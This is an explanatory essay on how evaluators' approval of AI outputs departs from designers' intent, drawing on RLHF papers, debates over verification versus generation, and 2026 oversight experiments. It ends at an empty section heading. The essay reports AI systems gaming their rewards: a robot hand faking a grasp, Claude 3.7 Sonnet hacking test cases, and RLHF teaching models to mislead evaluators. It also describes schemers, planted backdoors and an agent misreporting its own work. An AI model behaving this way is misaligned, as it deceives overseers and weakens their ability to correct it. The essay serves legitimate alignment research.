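# How far evaluators' approval of AI outputs departs from what designers intend

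## Approval, intent and how to measure the difference

Developers of AI systems often want things, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary, that they cannot define in a form a computer can score. They can instead show people a system's outputs, ask which ones are good, and adjust the system to produce more of what people liked. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all went through some version of this process.

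This kind of training uses *approval*, the verdict an evaluator gives with the time, knowledge and view of the work available. The evaluator may be a person, an automated test, or a model that imitates people's verdicts. Designers are aiming for *intent*, which is what they want an output to achieve, as a fully informed judge with unlimited time would assess it. The two agree on many outputs, because some flaws, such as a reply in the wrong language, are easy to spot. They differ when an evaluator approves flawed work or rejects good work. Researchers disagree about how often that happens and on which kinds of task.

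### From ratings to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes behaviour that earns high rewards more likely. Most tasks, unlike video games, have no built-in score, and a person can't score every attempt because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) got around this with a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict human ratings and scores attempts in people's place during training. In the paper's experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

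Their method runs three processes at the same time. In the first, reinforcement learning trains the agent to act in ways the reward model currently scores highly. In the second, software picks pairs of one- or two-second video clips of the agent, and a person marks which clip is better, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared. The third refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The people in these experiments were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They averaged three to five seconds per comparison, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time.

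The refitting step uses a simple formula. Write r₁ and r₂ for the total reward that the reward model assigns to the first and the second clip. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If two options have equal total rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one raises the higher option's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. Chess ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. Fitting the reward model means searching for the rewards that make people's actual choices as likely as possible, whether or not those choices were right.

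Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because raters make mistakes at some constant rate even when the better clip is obvious. This accounts for careless mistakes, which average out over hundreds or thousands of comparisons. It doesn't account for a mistake that the rater makes every time the same flaw comes up. The reward model learns that mistake as a preference, because the two look the same in the data.

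OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the method, contains both the case for training on approval and an early example of its failure. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the result was less elegant. Because a backflip is easy to judge but hard to specify, training on approval matched the designers' intent better here than the reward function they wrote.

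A robot hand being trained to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp from the evaluator's one viewing angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. OpenAI concluded at the time that the training method works only as well as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

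### What designers want, what evaluators say, what training rewards

With chatbots, "human feedback" can mean several things, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three of them in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The "oracle reward" represents intent, or what the developers truly want, such as a program that works. People's approval is the "human reward", which is what evaluators say in practice, usually as individuals short of time. The training reward is the approval of an automatic evaluator built to resemble people. It is a cheap stand-in for the human reward and the only one of the three that training directly increases.

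Their programming experiment defines each of these rewards concretely. A model writes a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Under the oracle reward, the program is correct if it passes every unit test in the set, which has 34 tests per problem on average. A unit test runs the program on an input and compares the result with the right one. The human reward comes from computer science and electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, these evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, and the tests were simple. Wen and colleagues therefore based the training reward on only the two simplest tests in the set.

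That crude check, which used only two easy tests, predicted a student's verdicts almost as well as another student's verdicts did. Its correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one student and another. The full set of tests, which showed whether a program worked, predicted the verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

The training reward can depart from what people would say, and what people say can depart from what designers intend. The first kind of departure has produced cases such as a boat in a racing game that circled and hit the same target repeatedly, and summaries that scored well on an automatic measure of word overlap but were barely readable. Wen and colleagues consider these cases less harmful because a person who looks at the output can see the problem and reject it. Fresh ratings also help. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting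 comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. But if the evaluators themselves miss flaws in the output, more of their ratings will only reinforce the reward model's error. Optimists and pessimists disagree about this second kind of departure. Wen and colleagues report a case of it, in which RLHF raised human approval while barely raising correctness.

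Approval can also depart from intent when evaluators fail to recognize a good output. Suppose someone trains a chess program on a club player's opinion of each move. The program will learn to play the moves he admires. He won't approve of a sacrifice that leads to an advantage twelve moves later if he can't see why it works. The designer then gets weaker chess than the program could have played, even though nobody has been fooled.

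Intent is harder to pin down than approval, partly because one has to specify whose intent it is. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) asks how to create agents that act in accordance with the *user's* intentions. A chatbot's user and designer can want different things (a user may be quite happy with flattery), and intent here means the designer's. Any experiment also has to replace the fully informed judge with a practical substitute. In the question-answering half of the study by Wen and colleagues, the correct answer to a question about a long passage is whatever three to five people settled on without a time limit, while the evaluators under test had three minutes. The comparison therefore measures the difference between hurried and unhurried reading and would miss any error that both groups share.

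### Where the question comes from

In the older arguments for AI risk, a system's capability and its goals were separate matters. An extremely capable system could have almost any goal, so a designer who made a small mistake in writing the goal down would end up with a powerful system pursuing the wrong one. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview about these arguments, particularly the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version. Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, was one of several critics in those years who objected that, in machine learning, the same training that makes a system capable also shapes what it does with that capability.

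If an AI system's capabilities and goals develop together under supervision, its developers have many chances to correct the goals. For example, a developer who rewards a cleaning robot for the wrong thing will at first get a robot that cleans badly, rather than a brilliant one with an alien purpose. The developer notices the bad cleaning and changes the reward.

The reply was that training does shape the system, but toward the evaluator's approval. Garfinkel said he recorded the interview about a year before its release, so around the middle of 2019. In March of that year, Paul Christiano (2019) had already described in *What failure looks like* how measurable outcomes diverge from good ones. Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from preferences, so he was writing about a weakness in a method he had helped to build. He paired goals that are easy to measure with the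 goals that matter, such as persuading a person with helping them find out what is true, and reducing reported crimes with preventing crime. Trial and error works on the easily measured goals because the results come back quickly and can be counted. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between what is measured and what matters.

Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, illustrates the problem with a hiring analogy. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it, using only work trials that an eight-year-old could design. Some candidates want to help, some do whatever pleases the child in the short run (Cotra calls them sycophants), and some have their own plans and behave well until they have the job (schemers). All three kinds can pass the trials. Her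 example of a sycophantic model is a financial adviser that earns approval when its customers make money, and learns to put them into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. People may later notice such behaviour and penalise it, but Cotra thought it very unclear whether that would teach a model to stop or to hide the behaviour better.

Garfinkel's objection still partly holds. Training does filter out goals that lead to visibly bad work, which is much more than the classic arguments allowed for. Bad work still gets through when an evaluator can't tell it from good work, and how much gets through is an empirical question that depends on the task and the evaluator. Scheming is a separate problem. If a model did flawless work throughout training for reasons of its own, approval and intent would not differ during that time, and no measurement of its outputs could reveal the scheming.

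### The two claims

Optimists claim that approval tracks intent closely enough to rely on, because checking work is easier than doing it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that "evaluation is easier than generation for a lot of tasks that we care about", and he counted alignment research among them. On this view, an evaluator who is less able than the system can still steer it, and people will find the evaluator's mistakes and improve the checks. Cotra writes that optimists also tend to expect a model rewarded for honest answers where people can check to give honest answers where they can't. Leike was still generally optimistic after the growth of reinforcement learning, when he wrote *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". He also acknowledged failures, including that Anthropic's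 Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to hack test cases, getting the tests to pass without solving the problem.

Pessimists hold that the difference between approval and intent is small on the tasks people usually look at and grows on long, technical or persuasive ones. The results of work that takes days may show only later, technical work can contain errors that the evaluator lacks the knowledge to see, and a persuasive output influences the judgement meant to assess it. A pessimist can still grant that today's systems mostly behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is quite positive about current models but very worried about later ones. He writes that if all that remained were to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, the problem would belong at the trivial end of the scale. Successes on detectable problems therefore don't change his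 view much, since both sides predicted them.

### Three measures

Comparing evidence from different experiments requires a batch of outputs, an evaluator's verdict on each, and a *ground truth*, the reference answer an experiment uses to stand in for intent. These give three measures.

- The *approval gap* is the share of outputs approved minus the share that meet intent, in percentage points.
- The *false approval rate* is, of the outputs that fail intent, the share approved. Statisticians call it the false positive rate.
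- The *wrong share* is, of the outputs approved, the share that fail intent.

Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. On a fairly easy set of tasks, where 70 of every 100 outputs are correct, the evaluator approves 63 correct outputs and 9 wrong ones, or 72 in total. The approval gap is 2 points, and the wrong share is 9 out of 72, or 12.5%. If the same evaluator judges harder tasks, where only 30 of every 100 outputs are correct, it approves 27 correct outputs and 21 wrong ones, or 48 in total. Although the evaluator's skill has not changed, the approval gap has risen to 18 points and the wrong share to about 44%.

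| Correct outputs per 100 | Correct but rejected | Wrong but approved | Approved in all | Approval gap (points) | Wrong share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 9 | 3 | 84 | −6 | 3.6% |
| 75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75 | 0 | 10% |
| 70 | 7 | 9 | 72 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 50 | 5 | 15 | 60 | 10 | 25% |
| 30 | 3 | 21 | 48 | 18 | 44% |
| 10 | 1 | 27 | 36 | 26 | 75% |

The false approval rate is 30% in every row. The gap always equals the number of wrong outputs approved minus the number of correct outputs rejected, per 100 outputs. For this evaluator, it widens by 4 points whenever the number of correct outputs falls by 10, so harder tasks alone are enough to widen it.

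A larger gap on harder tasks is therefore weak evidence that people are easier to fool on those tasks. Showing that would require a higher false approval rate. Wen and colleagues compared this rate before and after RLHF only on questions that the model got wrong both times, so a change in the mix of questions could not explain any difference. Even then, the rate depends on the outputs as well as the evaluators, because the same people can approve a small share of clumsy errors and a large share of well-argued ones.

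The wrong share matters most to anyone who has to use the approved work, and it can be high even with a decent evaluator. In the bottom row, the evaluator catches 70% of the bad outputs, but three quarters of the outputs it approves are still bad.

The measures also depend on the threshold for approval. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators for their confidence in steps of 25% and counted anything above 50% as approval, so an evaluator who was exactly undecided counted as disapproving. Changing the threshold changes the approval gap even when evaluators' knowledge stays the same. A stricter evaluator approves fewer wrong outputs but also rejects more correct ones.

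The gap can therefore be near zero even when the evaluator makes many mistakes. In the row with 75 correct outputs, the evaluator approves exactly 75, but 15 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. If half the outputs in a batch were correct and the evaluator judged each one by tossing a coin, then on average the gap would be zero and half of the approved outputs would be wrong. False approvals and false rejections cancel when the gap is calculated, but not in training, where false approvals reward flawed outputs and false rejections penalise correct ones.

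## The theoretical argument over whether checking is easier than doing

The optimists' principle that checking work (*verification*) is easier than doing it (*generation*) is not specific to AI. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argued that it holds in many domains, with examples from formal problems, games, consumer products, employment and the peer review of research papers. OpenAI relied heavily on this principle in its plan to have AI systems produce alignment research while people, with AI assistance, evaluated it.

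### Leike's examples and exceptions

Games are a simple example of checking being easier than doing. Someone who could never play professional football can still read the scoreboard and see whose half the ball is usually in. A viewer of StarCraft, a strategy game in which players build armies, can compare the two players' units and economies. Leike argues that any game worth watching must be like this, because the audience has to be able to follow it and the best players have to stand out. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike adds that there would otherwise be no professional athletes, because nobody would know whether they were any good.

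Spectator sports are a biased sample, though, because a game that nobody could follow would not have drawn spectators. Spectators also rely largely on the scoreboard to judge who is doing well, and most work doesn't come with one. Leike himself notes that positions in chess, which has no running score, can be hard to evaluate well.

He points out that comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one, even on vague qualities such as how nice the phone is to hold. His counterexample among consumer products is nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or active ingredients their sellers claim. Testing a pill takes expensive laboratory equipment. Most buyers can only take it and see how they feel, and low-quality products are often widespread.

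Leike's argument from employment starts from the fact that companies spend much less time assessing each person's work than that person spent doing it, because matching that time would be too expensive. He infers that these brief assessments must carry real information. If they didn't, promotions and firings would be close to random, and companies that skipped performance reviews would outcompete those that did them. He doesn't claim that the information is perfect, and a manager can easily do better than random while still approving a lot of bad work. If half the work is bad, and a manager approves 90% of the good work and 60% of the bad, then 40% of what the manager approves is bad.

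Leike concedes that checking is not easier than doing for some tasks. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a string of binary data is an encrypted picture of a dog. In both cases the producer has something the checker lacks, either a practised hand or a key.

Leike is also cautious about adversarial work, meaning work built to get past the checker. Programs that play Go better than any human have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. His hypothetical example from AI research is a backdoor, a hidden way to make a model misbehave. Someone can plant one by controlling only the randomness during training. A reviewer of the training code who didn't know this would miss an important flaw.

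Leike's last caveat concerns code that the reviewer isn't allowed to run. Programmers normally learn a lot by running a program and watching what happens. But if the code might contain a trojan, or might break out of its sandbox (a sealed-off environment for untrusted software), running it could do the damage. He leaves open whether reading such code is easier than writing it, and says that rewriting it from scratch could be less work than finding a hidden flaw. So the optimists' own statement of the principle already leaves out much of what worries pessimists.

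### What NP shows

Leike's formal example is the belief, shared by most computer scientists, that P and NP are different. Both are classes of problems, where a "problem" is a family of questions of the same form and of every size. Computer scientists count a method as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a piece of evidence that some method can check in polynomial time. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes the open question as whether every problem that can be verified in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

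Suppose a host has 50 guests and two dining rooms, and wants to meet a long list of demands of the form "Ann goes in the east room, or Bob goes in the west room, or Carol goes in the east room." There are 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) ways to divide the guests. A computer that tried a million of them per second would need about 36 years, and with 60 guests it would need more than 36,000 years. But the host can check a finished seating plan by reading down the list once. For many such lists, clever methods can find a plan far faster than trying every division. No known method is fast on every list, and none exists if P and NP differ.

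Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku and website development as examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but verifying that the site works takes very little time. The website check is less complete, though. Checking a sudoku solution catches any error in it, while a quick look at a website shows whether the pages load and the buttons work, but not whether the site leaks passwords.

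The gap between P and NP gives less support than it first appears to for the claim that checking is easier than doing, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check. John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* restates the optimists' principle as the claim that verification is easier than generation among problems for which verification is easy, which he calls rather less impressive.

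The definition also covers only "yes" answers. If someone tells the host that no seating plan can meet all the demands, there may be no short proof for her to check, and as far as anyone knows she might have to go through a huge number of plans to be sure. A commenter under Wentworth's post applied this to AI, saying that the question "does this plan avoid having a dangerous message hidden in it?" is more like confirming that no seating plan works than like checking one that does. Even when a plan hides nothing, seeing it doesn't make that easy to verify.

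Many practical tasks aren't problems in this formal sense. The discussion under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) includes the example of a shopper who wants the refrigerator that is best by the shopper's own long-term values. To place this task in NP, someone would have to write down a precise test that the best refrigerator passes and all others fail, and the shopper has no idea how to do that. Another commenter replied that the difficulty is that the shopper doesn't yet have a mathematical question, not that the task needs too much computing. That seems right, and it means the distinction between P and NP is no evidence either way about whether checking is easier than doing for fuzzy tasks, where experts don't agree on clear criteria.

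### A program that halts

Wentworth gives an example of a problem where generating a solution is easier than verifying one. A program halts if it eventually finishes. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one that prints "hello" and stops will do. Verification is harder because no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Suppose a method could correctly tell whether any program halts or runs forever. A programmer could then write a program that applies the method to the program's own text, goes into an endless loop if the verdict is "halts", and stops if the verdict is "runs forever". Either way the method is wrong about this program, so no method can be right about every program.

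Several commenters objected that the comparison is lopsided because the person generating can pick one easy program, while the person verifying must handle programs from anyone. Verification looks impossible only because of that requirement. A program with no loops and no calls to itself obviously halts, so trivial programs like this are also easy to check.

One commenter suggested a cleaner example. Multiplying two prime numbers, say 83 and 97, gives 8,051. Someone who is given only 8,051 and asked whether it is the product of exactly two primes has to look for factors. With primes that are hundreds of digits long, the multiplication still takes an instant, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time. Checking becomes easy again if the person who made the number also hands over the two primes.

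How hard it is to check work depends on what comes with it. Another commenter concluded that a checker can demand a proof with each program and reject any pair whose proof is too hard to follow, which keeps checking easy. This works where proofs exist, but much useful work, including most advice and plans, doesn't come with anything like a proof.

The thread also contains a more formal defence of the principle. For a fixed yes-or-no problem, with a free choice of what counts as evidence, checking can never be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the evidence, work out the answer himself, and compare it with the one he was given. The argument is correct, but it relies on the checker being able to solve the problem. A person who rates the output of a more capable system may not be able to, and in that case the argument doesn't establish whether checking is possible at all, let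 alone easier.

### Sending unclear work back

Christiano, whose work on learning from human preferences the optimists built on, replied under Wentworth's post that most people's intuition that checking is easier than doing comes from experience, not complexity theory. His examples included catching a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and seeing that a piece of software is useful without being able to write it. He thinks such experiences matter for delegating work to AI because they occur wherever people delegate work.

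He then offered a plainer version of the halting example, in which someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making one is easy, since you can aim for twelve inches. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments and careful thought about what "tall" means. But the person who asked for the pile doesn't have to judge it, because he can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic will halt only if arithmetic is inconsistent, and an evaluator who receives it can ask for a different program.

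This reply works well for borderline cases, where it trades one kind of error for another. Suppose that 50 of 100 programs work. Of these, 30 look fine to the evaluator and 20 are unclear. Of the 50 broken programs, 25 look broken, 20 are unclear and 5 look fine. A lenient evaluator approves everything that doesn't look broken. A strict evaluator approves only what looks fine, and so rejects 20 working programs along with 45 of the broken ones.

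| Evaluator | Working programs approved | Broken programs approved | Wrong share | False approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 50 | 25 | 33% | 50% |
| Strict | 30 | 5 | 14% | 10% |
| Strict, after the 20 unclear broken programs come to look fine | 30 | 25 | 45% | 50% |

The bottom row illustrates the thread's rejoinder that verification is likely to be harder than generation specifically when there is an adversary, possibly an implicit one. An adversary looks for cases that fool the checker. These cases look fine rather than borderline, so the strict evaluator has no reason to send them back. The approval gap in that row is only 5 points, even though nearly half of the approved programs are broken.

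A training process that raises approval can act as an adversary without being a person or having a plan, because it favours whichever outputs pass, including those that pass because the evaluator has missed something. A commenter on Wentworth's later post made the same distinction between work that leaves a reviewer unsure and work that the reviewer is sure about but wrong. The commenter considered the first kind not too risky, because the reviewer can ask for an explanation, and expected the second kind to be a small group for a good reviewer. Christiano's reply depends on that group being small and staying small after training.

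### Finding a flaw and confirming one

Christiano's other reply deals with adversaries directly. He grants that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. He thinks this is almost entirely because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place, while a defender has to search everywhere. But once somebody has found the flaw and pointed it out, it is usually quite easy to confirm. He therefore proposes that an AI system search for flaws and that people confirm the ones it reports. Verification is then easier than generation again, but what people verify is a claim about a flaw.

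Some evidence for this comes from the Underhanded C Contest, which in 2015 asked programmers to solve a simple data-processing problem with innocent-looking code that covertly did something malicious. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that the scenario came from arms control, where inspectors may have to trust monitoring software. Christiano looked at some of the contest's results and found that laypeople could quickly recognize the tricks once someone had pointed them out. He asked for examples of attacks that take a lot of time or expertise even to recognize as plausible, and said he hadn't seen any.

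Another participant in the thread asked how this helps. An AI system reports problems one at a time, and people fix each one until the reports stop. They still don't know whether the code does exactly what they intended, because confirming individual flaws doesn't establish that.

Computer security has long faced this difficulty. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, compares "this system is secure" to "all swans are white". Both are universal claims, which one counterexample can refute but no number of favourable observations can confirm. Even a mathematical proof that software is secure rests on assumptions about the world that observation can refute but not confirm. Luu's *Testing v. informal reasoning* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and disagrees with people who conclude from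 it that programmers should test less and rely more on informal reasoning about code. The objection is reasonable, since a method that can't prove the absence of bugs may still be the best one available.

A search that finds no flaw is also evidence that a program is sound, though not proof. Suppose half of all programs have a serious flaw, and an AI helper finds the flaw 80% of the time when there is one. After one empty search, the chance that a program is flawed drops from 50% to about 17%. A second empty search, by another helper, lowers it to about 4% if the second helper's misses are independent of the first's. If both helpers overlook the same kinds of flaw, the chance stays at 17% however many times they repeat the search. Systematic errors, which recur whenever the same kind of flaw appears, therefore do more harm here than careless ones.

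In this arrangement the evaluator approves any program without a confirmed flaw. The false approval rate is the share of flawed programs in which the search finds nothing, or 20% with one helper. Easy confirmation keeps the evaluator from rejecting good programs over false alarms and lets a person catch a helper that makes things up. But it doesn't lower that 20%, which depends on how well the helper searches and whether it reports what it finds. Christiano's reply therefore moves the problem from the evaluator to the helper. That may be progress, and researchers have tried to measure it in experiments with AI critics and with debate between AI systems.

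### Flaws that nobody notices

According to the reply in the thread, Christiano's failure to find hard-to-confirm flaws is weaker evidence that they are rare than it looks. People would mostly fail to notice such flaws, and if someone did present one, others would have trouble confirming it. He would therefore be likely to find none whether they were common or rare, so people have to rely on what they already believed.

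Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees. People can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, or ten hours, or a hundred, and for flaws that only an expert can follow. He also pointed to fields where people can test a claim directly. If Alice says that a program has a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by attacking the program.

Such evidence is worth having because, if there are many flaws that take a thousand hours to confirm, there should also be some that take ten.

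But it covers only flaws that somebody eventually finds, and it works best in software, where an attack either succeeds or fails. Nobody can rerun a business strategy or a piece of legal advice to see whether a suspected flaw was real.

One argument in the thread used jury trials as an example from outside software. It held that juries are notoriously unreliable, so there must be situations in which one lawyer points out a flaw in another's case and an ordinary person can't confirm it. A commenter objected that juries might be unreliable for other reasons, such as courts explaining the criteria badly or jurors ignoring them. Trials can't settle the point without a record of which verdicts were wrong and why. Experiments can provide better evidence, because researchers can choose tasks with known answers and count the flaws that evaluators miss.

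### Household goods and the air conditioner

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth applies the argument to household purchases. He expects that if he researched his keyboard, water bottle, desk or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed, that make his life worse, and that he would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, they don't affect sales, and manufacturers have no reason to spend money on removing them.

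His main example is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which he and Christiano had debated at length. An air conditioner uses a stream of air to carry heat out of a room. A single-hose unit takes this air from the room and blows it outside. Warm air then leaks in around the doors and windows to replace it, which undoes part of the cooling. A two-hose unit draws the air from outdoors and avoids most of this.

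A buyer standing in front of the single-hose unit feels cold air and correctly concludes that it works. To see how much cooling he is losing, he could compare it with a two-hose unit in the same room on an equally hot day. He could also read about the difference in a few minutes, but only if he knew there was something to look up. Expert ratings are the usual remedy for this kind of ignorance, but Wentworth thinks the energy ratings for portable air conditioners are bad too.

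One product can't show that most household goods are like this. A commenter reported the opposite experience, mostly discovering clever features that weren't obvious at first when learning more about popular items. Both accounts are impressions rather than measurements, and Wentworth's claim would take a lot of work to test because it makes weak predictions about a great many objects, each of which would need its own investigation.

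The more basic reply is that Wentworth's claim, even if true, counters a stronger view than delegation requires. His best guess was that Christiano thinks verification is generally "easy". A commenter replied that delegation requires only that, for many tasks, getting a result of a given quality takes less work if you delegate and evaluate than if you do everything yourself. The buyer of the single-hose unit couldn't have built an air conditioner, and he is cooler with a flawed one than with none. He was right to delegate even though he approved a product with a flaw he didn't see.

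Even this weaker claim fails in some cases. The same discussion describes a company in which 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. The company can't afford to test the whole product repeatedly. The product launches and fails, and the worker who built one small connector still doesn't know whether he did his job correctly, because finding out which parts failed would be a large project of its own. Checking one person's contribution could easily take more work than making it did. Long-horizon tasks, which have many dependent steps, often pose the same problem.

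### A comparison of costs

The claim that checking is easier than doing compares the effort each takes, but leaves out how many mistakes the checker makes. Someone who glances at a program for ten seconds spends less effort than the programmer did, but may approve a program that doesn't work.

In the exchange under Wentworth's post, one reply to Christiano argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that if including an error carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. Both are right, because checking and doing each take more work as the standard rises. Suppose a program takes eight hours to write, a two-hour review misses 30% of broken programs, and reducing that to 5% takes a twelve-hour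 review. Checking is then easier than doing at the lower standard and harder at the higher one, unless writing a program to the higher standard also takes more than twelve hours.

How reliable checking needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake can do. Christiano says that delegating to AI requires only a "meaningful probability of being caught". If each attempt at fraud independently has a 10% chance of being discovered, someone who tries it 20 times has about an 88% chance of getting caught at least once. That is a serious deterrent to a person with a career to lose, and it helps a developer who can retrain a system after catching it. It is much less reassuring if a single success does irreversible harm, since each attempt still has a 90% chance of going undetected.

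The same arithmetic applies to honest mistakes. Suppose a task takes ten hours to do and one hour to check, and 5% of approved outputs are wrong. Checking is ten times faster than doing, but whether delegating is worthwhile also depends on how long a wrong output takes to fix. If it takes 20 hours, delegating takes two hours on average and is clearly worthwhile. If it takes 1,000 hours, delegating takes 51 hours on average, and the person should probably have done the work himself, assuming he could have done it without error.

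The theoretical argument establishes that checking can take far less effort than doing on some tasks and more on others, and that good evidence supplied with the work can make checking easier than doing on a task where it was harder. It doesn't put an upper limit on the false approval rate. An evaluator whose checks take a hundredth of the effort of the work might miss 2% of the flawed outputs or 60%. Finding the rate requires giving evaluators outputs known to be flawed and counting how many they approve.

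## Experiments on how often people approve wrong outputs

Experiments with outputs of known correctness can measure both the false approval rate and the *false rejection rate*, the share of correct outputs that evaluators reject. Either rate can be misleading on its own, because an evaluator can bring it to zero by giving every output the same verdict.

Four experiments published in 2026 asked people to check an AI agent's web research, an AI judge's scores for teaching videos, and two kinds of AI-written code. People let through between 46% and 61% of the flawed outputs.

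### Answers from a web agent

An AI agent that works in a web browser can take many steps to answer a question. The user gets the answer and a *trace*, a log of the agent's steps with explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of whether people can use such a trace to catch mistakes made by Microsoft's Magentic-UI agent. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

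In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. One of nine attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart went wrong, compared with five of ten to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site and ten of twelve to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

These figures include participants who noticed a mistake but still couldn't get a correct answer, so they aren't false approval rates. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right total. Other mistakes were harder to see. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to a section whose heading was already on the screen. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart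 and believed it, but the cart held only two.

Participants also disagreed about what the correct answer was. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed this each wanted a different calculation. One of them also noticed that the agent had found only five of the six recipes, and considered that good enough. An experimenter who defines the ground truth can therefore count something as an error that the user would knowingly accept.

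In the second study, participants judged whether finished answers were correct. The study compared three ways of summarising the trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to the evidence, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the linked paragraph and 65% with the specification. The tasks also differed between the displays, which may explain part of the gap. Participants could reply that they had insufficient information, so they didn't necessarily approve the wrong answers they failed to recognise.

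People who approved a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One person wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page, and a flowchart of the plan doesn't show that mistake.

In the third study, the researchers built the specification into a new interface and compared it with the old one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four per interface, and half of the answers were wrong. They could use the browser freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The results below have been converted into counts.

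| | Old interface | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers approved | 11 of 24 (46%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 24 (0%) |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they approved a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when they approved a correct answer (1–7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, entirely because participants rejected fewer correct answers. They approved as many wrong answers as before. To me, the change in their confidence makes this result look worse than the accuracy figures alone suggest.

 

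With the old interface, people were much less confident about their wrong approvals than about their right ones, so a supervisor could have sent low-confidence approvals for a second look. With the new interface, confidence no longer distinguished wrong approvals from right ones. But there were only eleven wrong approvals per interface, so a larger study might find a weaker effect.

One likely cause is the list of requirements, in which the researchers put a green tick beside each one the agent claimed in its trace to have met, even when the claim was wrong. They suspect that the ticks raised people's confidence.

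Participants tended to check the parts where a mistake would be easy to see, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant said they could check particular facts but couldn't tell whether the agent's search had been complete. A trace records the pages the agent opened, so it is little help in finding omissions, such as a better source the agent never looked for.

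With the old interface, participants spent an average of 252 seconds on the wrong answers they approved and 271 seconds on those they caught, so haste doesn't explain much of this. Many redid the task themselves in the browser. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, so ordinary users may well miss more than 46% of wrong answers.

### Teachers and planted errors

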